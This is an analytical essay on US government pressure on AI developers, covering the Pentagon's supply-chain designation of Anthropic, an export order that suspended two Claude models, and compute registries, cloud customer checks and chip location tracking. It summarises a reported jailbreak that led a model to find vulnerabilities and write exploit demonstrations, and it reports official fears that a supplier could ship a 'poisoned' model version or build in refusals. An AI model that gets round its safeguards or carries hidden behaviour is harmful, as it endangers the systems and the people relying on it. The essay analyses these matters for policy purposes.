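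The formal reasons came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

Several agencies blocked Claude within hours of the president's post. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government offered no evidence against these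 figures.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had issued the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The statutes are similar, but a few differences in wording mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
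| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

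The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stopped the government from applying the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

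In the California case, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She read § 3252 as a law about covert attacks, which are quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Congress had been worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

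She also found that Hegseth had skipped the safeguards in the law. It required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees contained no such discussion. The department's regulations required the under-secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company he was assessing.

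The government's security argument changed during the case. In March, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it, the government relied instead on the risk that a future version would arrive "poisoned". Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, that the department tests every new version before using it, and that nobody had shown why those tests would fail.

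Lin relied largely on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Michael had written in the memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, and had done so without first giving it a chance to respond. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, and it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

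The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the 2018 Act by training it not to do certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason, so the government did not have to show bad intent.

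MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports why the majority saw a danger. Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was able and willing to enforce contract limits through training, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

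The majority found that Hegseth made the designation because the negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. It excused the lack of advance notice as a matter of urgency, since the Iran war began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept a secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

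The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin treated the limits on the military version as contract terms. She noted that the best-known refusals happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, a problem that Anthropic worked with the government to fix. Katsas treated the refusals as a sign of what Anthropic could do to any model. Both can be right about the technology, because Anthropic cannot change a copy that the Pentagon already holds but can train the next one differently. The disagreement then depends on whether the Pentagon's testing would detect the difference.

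Winning in California did not get Anthropic back into defence work, because the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active obligation. They may have to find where they use Claude in government work, report it and remove it. The government's appeal against the California preliminary injunction was on hold until the Washington court ruled.

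On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, with all its judges sitting if necessary. Anthropic argues that the ruling has turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts seldom agree to such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition still appeared to be pending at the start of December.

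### Was the designation an abuse?

The security measure could be defensible even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk whatever the supplier intends. This concern is reasonable because a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and a company that believes strongly in its limits might build them into later versions. The Pentagon could also point out that it had only recently begun to depend on these systems and had little experience of how they fail.

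But that argument supports changing suppliers, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may do so. It is a weaker argument for a designation that bars contractors from using Claude in their defence work, and it does not support the ban on all commercial dealings.

The ultimatum is the strongest evidence of coercion. Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic the designation if it signed the clause, yet a company that might secretly poison its models would be no safer after signing. The government later said in court that its worry existed regardless of its contractual rights. If that was true in February, the offer to drop the matter made no sense as a security measure. A defender could answer that signing would have been some evidence of good faith and that refusing was evidence of bad faith. That is possible, but then the finding of danger depends heavily on whether the company gave in.

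Several things would help to separate the two readings:

- Documents from before 24 February in which Pentagon security staff worried about Anthropic would support the government. The record contains none. Its earliest risk document is a contractor's preliminary report dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum.
- The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for intrusions. Finding any would change the picture, but it has not claimed to have found any.
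- Other suppliers' models also refuse some requests. If the Pentagon assessed those models by the same standard, the designation would look more like a policy and less like a punishment.
- The government says it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. A supplier that had quietly refused similar terms would provide a test.

On the public record, the ban on all dealings with military contractors was an abuse, because the government conceded that it had no legal basis. The narrower exclusion is harder to judge. Two of the three appeals judges found it lawful, but it could still be coercive, and the concession demanded in the ultimatum would have done little to reduce the stated danger.

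Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises contractors, asks how far the majority's reasoning could go. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might threaten to suspend an account over unpaid bills. Either could disrupt military work without malice. The appeals court has not said that such companies are supply-chain risks, but its reading of "manipulate" leaves officials plenty of room to argue that a supplier of adjustable software poses such a risk.

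### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look dangerous.

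Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a government letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, describes it as an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Some accounts say the company had 90 minutes' notice, but Anthropic's statements say only that the order took effect immediately.

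The legal form of the order is only partly clear, because Anthropic's statements don't reproduce the letter or name the provision behind it. American export rules let the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule, which would fit what Anthropic describes. The same rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Treating ordinary use of a chatbot the same way is more novel, since a customer who asks Fable 5 to correct some code never receives the model itself.

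#### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Americans were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time. An online service can usually estimate where a customer is, but location does not establish citizenship, since an American may log in from Paris or a French citizen from Ohio. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may know the business but not the person typing. Because the order was already in force, any mistake could have violated it. The company therefore switched off both models for all customers and left its older models running.

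An order that names only some users works as a total shutdown when the developer cannot tell those users apart from the rest. Officials may not have intended this effect. Anthropic's statement called the episode a misunderstanding, and an official used to chip exports, where each shipment has a known buyer, might not have foreseen it. But once officials have seen the effect, they can get a shutdown by issuing a narrower order, which is easier to defend than an explicit shutdown order.

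#### The evidence behind the order

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to find a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and says that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same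 demonstration.

If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this too is Anthropic's account. A government worried about a bypass might also care less about the particular flaws described in the report than about what the same technique could do with harder targets.

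#### Eighteen days and four commitments

Anthropic complied and negotiated. With the government's help, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

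On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

1. Designated agencies will get expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
2. Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat reports with them before publication.
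3. It will assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint research and government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary common standard for security and testing.

Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation and partly as new proposals. It did not say that the government had demanded them in exchange for lifting the order. The timing makes an exchange likely but does not show who proposed what. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more of its partners, so the government kept some influence over who could use that model.

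Anthropic appears not to have sued over the order. Its two statements discuss compliance and cooperation but don't mention a legal challenge. A suit would have been difficult because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. After the controls ended, a judge would also have had much less to decide. So no court has ruled on whether the government may use export controls to stop people from using a commercial AI model.

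### Was the June order an abuse?

A critic of the order would first point out that the administration was fighting Anthropic in two courts when it stopped the company's most valuable new products, on evidence it would not put in writing. By Anthropic's account, rival models could do the same things and stayed on sale. The order also fitted the danger badly. If Fable 5 could help hackers, an American hacker was as much of a threat as a foreign one, but the order on its face let Americans keep using it. Export control law is designed to deal with foreigners, not to manage the misuse of an AI model at home.

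The government's action is easier to defend here than in the Pentagon case. Anthropic itself said that the underlying model surpassed all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and someone had bypassed part of its protection within days of the launch. Officials could not immediately know how far the method could be extended, and waiting would have given attackers more time with the model. They may have used export controls simply because no other law let them act that quickly. Anthropic agreed in its first statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the process, which it said should rest on a statute and be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

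Later events mostly support the defensible reading. The government lifted the order after Anthropic fixed the reported problem, and the public commitments concern testing, jailbreaks and misuse. Anthropic continued its lawsuits against the Pentagon in June, which led to its victory in August, and it did not publicly give up its two limits on military use. Later in June, OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

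Access to the letter would show which legal power Commerce used and whether it had considered a narrower measure, such as a deadline for fixing the flaw. Access to the Amazon report would let independent testers check Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same. It would also help to know whether officials had received comparable reports about rival models and how they handled them. Internal messages that gave the lawsuits as a reason for the order would be strong evidence of retaliation, while a technical assessment written before 12 June would be evidence against it. For now, the order looks like a hasty use of an ill-suited power for a plausible security reason, and there is little evidence that officials meant to punish Anthropic.

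### Why a company may give in before a court rules

A company that thinks an order is unlawful still has to decide whether fighting is worth the cost. In the simplest version it compares two amounts. Let C be the cost of the concession that officials want, L the money that the company loses each day under the order, and T the number of days it expects to wait for relief from a court. It gives in when

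C < L × T

The strength of a company's legal case matters only through its effect on T. A company that is almost certain to win eventually may still settle, because a court cannot restore the weeks the company spent with nothing to sell.

Suppose a developer has annualized revenue of $47 billion, and an order stops models that bring in a fifth of it. Those models earn $9.4 billion a year, or about $25.8 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown would cost about $460 million. These figures are assumptions, since Anthropic has not published how much it lost in June.

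The court cases against the Pentagon give some idea of how long T might be. Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and at the same daily rate that wait would cost about $0.44 billion. The Washington court took 200 days to decide, which would cost about $5.2 billion, and Anthropic lost. If the developer in the example thinks it has an even chance of relief after 17 days and will otherwise wait 200, its expected wait is about 108 days, and it should accept any concession that costs less than roughly $2.8 billion.

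The real loss could be smaller, because some customers would switch to the company's older models and keep paying, or larger, because others would leave for a rival and not come back. Profit could fall by less than revenue if some costs stopped, though a developer that rents its chips must keep paying for most of them. A new model earns most before competitors catch up, so the first weeks of a shutdown would probably cost more than later ones.

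The formula fits Anthropic's behaviour in June. An extra classifier and more government testing were a small burden compared with going weeks without its best models, particularly as the company already did some of that testing. We can therefore infer little from the settlement about whether the order was lawful or justified, because a company in that position would have had good reason to settle either way.

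In February Anthropic refused to concede, although it expected to lose billions. The money was only part of C in that case. The company said that dropping the two limits would betray its founding purpose, and it might also have lost the trust of staff and customers. It could still sell Claude to most customers while it waited for a judge to rule, which kept L lower than a complete shutdown would have.

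If officials learn that a company settles quickly, they may make further demands, so a developer that expects many such orders has a reason to fight an early one even if doing so loses money. But if officials keep each request modest and choose an order that stops sales at once, fighting will usually look too expensive at the time. Over several years, the company may then make concessions that it would have refused if officials had demanded them all together.

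## Compute registries and cloud customer checks

The government acted against Anthropic's models after they were finished. Compute registries and cloud customer checks apply earlier in development. Officials use them to learn who has enough chips to build the next powerful model and roughly what those chips are being used for.

### What a registry would record

A complete registry would list every large group of AI chips, with its owner, location and number of chips. It would also list large training runs, with the developer's name, the dates and the amount of computing used. Sastry and colleagues treat a chip registry and compulsory reports on training as separate options. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes combining them. The largest data centres would send anonymised usage reports to auditors, and inspectors would visit to check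 the reports against the machines.

The United States briefly had part of such a system under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, who held the resulting model weights and how they protected them, and red-teaming results. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second.

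The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials had mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence industries, so a permanent duty to report was unusual. Commerce began collecting reports by the end of January 2024 but did not publish its detailed requirements at the time. President Trump ended the duty when he revoked the order in January 2025. The Act remained in force, and a year later Hegseth was threatening to use another part of it against Anthropic.

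### How many chips it takes to reach 10^26

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, each chip completes

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold in that time is therefore

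10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000.

Nobody would reach the threshold by accident. A single chip would take almost 8,000 years, and a university with 500 chips would take about 16 years. Spreading the work over more time doesn't avoid the threshold, because it is based on total operations, so 16,000 chips running for 180 days would still reach it. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

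The leading developers, however, now cross this threshold easily. Anthropic's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025 equaled about 1.2 million H100s. If the company had used all of it for one run at the same efficiency, it would have passed 10^26 operations in under two and a half days. The threshold therefore identifies large companies better than it identifies their riskiest projects.

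Supporters of these controls see the small number of companies covered as an advantage. Belfield expects that regulators would need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest firms. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, expected customer checks to apply to "a handful of customers". They are right that this spares ordinary users and keeps compliance costs low. But an official can also learn a good deal about ten companies, including which ones have lawsuits against the government or contracts up for renewal, and can call all ten chief executives in an afternoon. Pressuring ten thousand companies one at a time would be impractical, and legislators would find it hard to ignore so many angry businesses.

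### How a cloud customer check works

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so a registry of chip owners would list the chips they use under Microsoft, Amazon or Google and would not show who uses them. Customer checks fill this gap by requiring cloud companies to find out who rents their hardware.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt the idea from banking. Their scheme would apply only to customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of the day. The cloud company would go through five steps:

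1. It identifies the customer from proof of incorporation and lists of directors. For key staff and major owners it also collects nationality, home address and government identity numbers.
2. It screens those names against sanctions and export control lists, and compares the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government.
3. It monitors how much computing the customer uses and whether the pattern fits the stated purpose.
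4. It reports customers who match the high-risk profile to the government.
5. It refuses large amounts of computing to anyone whom the rules exclude.

Some warning signs in the suggested profile are clear, such as a name on a sanctions list, but others need judgement, such as "strong links to a country of concern" or unclear sources of funding. Another warning sign is a request for significantly more computing power than developers typically used for current leading models. A lawful company trying to build the next frontier model could easily fit that description, so it might enter the high-risk file solely because of how much computing power it requested.

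Egan and Heim prefer this scheme to a blanket ban on Chinese access to export-controlled chips through the cloud. An exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold, but a cloud company can reduce or stop any customer's access at any time, whether the customer is Chinese or American.

### What the cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a cloud company could learn about a customer without looking at the customer's code or data. The company can learn a good deal from the records it already keeps for billing and for managing its machines.

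| What officials might ask | Can the cloud company tell? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, if it checks large customers rigorously |
| Is the customer training a large model or running one for users? | Probably, for large workloads |
| How many operations has the customer used? | Yes, by several methods |
| What data is the model learning from? | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |
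| Did the customer run a particular safety test? | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |
| Which model is running? | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

Network traffic can help distinguish training a model from serving it to users. A model that answers customers' questions needs a constant internet connection, whereas a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. Special hardware might one day let developers prove more about their work without revealing it, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues thought this needed further research.

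By contrast, cutting off a whole account was already "highly feasible", so a cloud company can stop a customer far more easily than it can determine whether the customer is dangerous. If an official claims that a training run is reckless, the company cannot check the claim from its own records. The customer may be able to disprove it only by giving someone else access to its code and data.

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to keep most records themselves and hand them over only when existing law requires it, for example under a warrant. They would add automatic reporting for cases such as very large training runs. Leaving records with the cloud company is safer for the customer than automatic reporting, since an official must at least give a legal reason to see them. Privacy law offers less help because, as they point out, laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation protect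 individuals' data and generally place fewer limits on information about companies.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general compute registry or requires cloud companies to identify all their large AI customers, though both have narrower rules.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report foreign training runs that might produce a model useful for malicious hacking, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). The identity check would have reached well beyond frontier AI, because it covered foreigners who opened or held accounts, however little computing they used. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related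 Customer Identification* (2024) adds that the commerce secretary could have exempted particular cloud companies or restricted customers from particular foreign jurisdictions.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a version based on a March 2025 copy, still listed the rule as a proposal, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal relied partly on Biden's order, which has been revoked, but also on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so a future administration would still have an order to build on.

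A different customer check took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the new rule affects much smaller users than Biden's order did.

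The supplier must find out whether the data centre checks its customers and who controls them. If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may also have to ask about their customers' customers.

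The rule also creates a small registry. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. BIS will learn a good deal from these reports about which American companies are building up computing power in those countries.

BIS's authority to make all of these changes is doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it.

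None of this requires an American cloud company to report an American developer that rents chips in the United States. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, adopted the 10^26 threshold, but it covers safety plans and incident reports, not lists of chips.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. Under the same assumptions, that would take about 3,200 chips running for 90 days. The Act does not require cloud companies to check their customers.

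Europe also has a register of data centres, created for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues note that sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their installed power, energy use and data traffic. Five hundred kilowatts can power only a few hundred advanced AI chips. The register doesn't record who rents the machines, but an official looking for AI data centres could start with it.

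### A registry as a target list

Suppose a government has a registry of domestic training runs, and an official wants a concession from one developer. The registry shows that the developer is using 60,000 chips at two sites and expects to finish a training run in March. The official orders an inspection for February. The inspection power is reasonable in itself, since a reckless developer could otherwise file false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, some prompted by suspicious events, and compare them to selective tax audits. But someone has to decide which events are suspicious. The inspectors might ask the developer to pause the run while they count chips and copy records. At $2 per chip per hour, each day's pause would cost about $2.9 million in rent alone.

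An inspection of a developer's registry entries will probably find a mistake. Developers change their plans, split work between sites and start experiments that turn into larger runs, so some entries will be late or inaccurate. An official can then offer to overlook the mistake if the developer cooperates on an unrelated matter. Similar mistakes in a rival's entries go unnoticed because nobody inspects them.

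A well-kept registry could also help expose this abuse. If ten companies reported similar runs and inspectors visited only the one that had criticised the government, a judge would have good evidence of selective treatment. Choosing most inspections at random would make the pattern even easier to see. Both safeguards require the judge to see the other companies' entries, which those companies will want to keep secret.

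Officials could use the registry to choose which chips to seize. The Institute for Law & AI reports suggestions that the Defense Production Act could give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. In theory, the government could also use the Act to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its conditions. The institute considers this unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive, because no president has used the power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. With a registry, officials could write an order naming the building, the cloud company and the number of chips.

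Even without a compute registry, officials could find out most of the information it would hold. Anthropic's main cloud providers are public knowledge, and large data centres are hard to hide. A registry would save officials some weeks of investigation and let them see the timing of unfinished work, which is the hardest thing to learn from outside. It would help them more with a new or secretive developer than with a famous one.

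### Telling a cloud company to drop a customer

An official who wants to stop a lawful developer can approach its cloud company instead of the developer, ask whether the company is comfortable with this customer, and mention an unspecified security concern. Heim and colleagues accept that a cloud company might act on intelligence from law enforcement that goes beyond what the company has verified itself. That may be necessary when the customer is a terrorist group, but it also means the company could cut off a customer without knowing whether the accusation is true.

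The cloud company finds a clause in its contract that lets it suspend accounts for security reasons, and tells the developer it is limiting access while it investigates. The developer has no government order to challenge, so its immediate dispute is with the cloud company. It looks for chips elsewhere, but other suppliers have few to spare. Egan and Heim also want cloud companies to share information about customers who try to evade the rules by splitting their work, so a rival supplier may already know that the developer is under suspicion.

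Something similar happened outside AI in December 2010, when Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked the company about it a day earlier, though Lieberman had no power to order the removal. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Amazon acted because of the inquiry or the violation, and officials who prefer to work through intermediaries benefit from that uncertainty.

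A cloud company may give in to government pressure sooner than the developer because it has less to lose. A customer that rents 32,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays about $1.5 million a day. If the chips stand idle for 30 days before someone else rents them, the cloud company loses about $46 million, and in a sold-out market it may lose much less. The developer could lose months of work. The cloud company also has its own business with the government to protect, and it may be building AI models that compete with its customer's.

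The November 2026 rule gives officials another way to press cloud companies. It does not exempt foreign data centres that American companies operate, and BIS decides licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule also extends BIS's existing power to impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. A cloud company waiting for licences for its foreign data centres has good reason to cooperate when the Commerce Department asks about a domestic customer.

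Some evidence suggests that suppliers already act before they have to. Earlier in November, before BIS announced its rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. BIS says that an older rule already applied when a restricted company was the main user of a data centre, so Nvidia may have been obeying the law. This shows how quickly a supplier can impose a limit on an entire market, but it is not evidence of political pressure.

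The largest developers have some protection. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and earn large sums from renting chips to it, so they would lose far more than $46 million by dropping it. They also kept doing business with Anthropic after Hegseth announced that no military contractor could. A smaller developer that relies on one cloud company, and has no investment from it, is much easier to cut off quietly.

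### Is it safer if officials can only watch?

Supporters of a registry could reply that a developer can keep training once it files its report, and that an official who dislikes the company learns something about it but gains no new power over it. A duty to report is clearly less dangerous than a licence, which a developer must wait for. Governments also need the reports because they otherwise depend on what companies choose to tell them.

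This is a good argument for a registry unconnected to other powers, but few of the proposals describe one. Belfield suggests that governments could allow only developers who submit to oversight to collect large numbers of advanced chips, and that notification could eventually become approval in advance. Whittlestone and colleagues propose that companies report large training runs or "possibly in the future apply for a license". Egan and Heim's customer check includes refusal from the start. These authors openly give safety reasons for each step, but a legislature that votes only for reporting should expect later requests for more powers.

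The November rule also shows how a duty to provide information can become a power to withhold chips. A data centre that won't describe its customers may lose its supply, even if none of those customers is Chinese. The penalty makes sense when the data centre is hiding something, but it is just as effective against one that is protecting a client's confidential business.

The reply also depends on who receives the reports. In the United States, BIS has used section 705 to collect information from industry, and it proposed the 2024 cloud rule. It also issues export licences and administers the system that puts government orders ahead of private ones. If BIS also ran the registry, the officials who read a developer's plans would work for the bureau that could withhold a licence from the developer's cloud company. An independent office that issued no licences would be less dangerous, if the law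 barred it from passing entries to BIS on request.

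## Chip tracking and remote disabling

A registry covers only the chips that companies report, and smugglers don't report theirs, so lawmakers also want a way to check where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling scheme, in which a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

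Most of the proposed remedies are hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in a chip or its firmware (the basic software that starts and runs the hardware) that report on or limit the chip's use. The mildest shows only the chip's approximate location, and the strongest can disable it.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the result back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old answer and replay it, and the signature shows which chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took. If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip satisfies

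d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so for a reply that takes 10 milliseconds the limit is

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The true distance is usually much shorter, since cables bend and the network equipment and chip take time to respond. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. However, a radio link carries signals at almost 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector would use that speed and allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km.

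A chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of it, which is precise enough for some purposes. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland or the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. In Europe the same response time would barely narrow down the chip's location, because London, Paris and Warsaw are all within 1,000 km of Frankfurt. Placing a chip within 100 km requires a response within a millisecond, so someone has to run a server nearby.

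A fast reply can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one doesn't show that it has moved, because the network may be congested or an engineer may have unplugged the machine for repairs. The test also locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so anyone who copied the key out of the chip could answer from another place. Copying the keys from thousands of chips would be much harder than copying one.

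### What a location check reveals

A location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what they are running on it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check, which is why the Commerce Department wrote its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. A single check also gives an official little power over an established AI developer, whose data centres are hard to hide anyway.

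Repeated checks on every chip could also show an official that a data centre added 20,000 chips in March, or that half of them went offline in June. Combined with the owners' names, these results would amount to a compute registry that doesn't depend on the owners' honesty. That would make it more useful for catching a developer who lies, but also more useful to an official choosing a target.

### Nvidia's location software

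Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 so that customers could monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in, but would not say whether it could help against smuggling.

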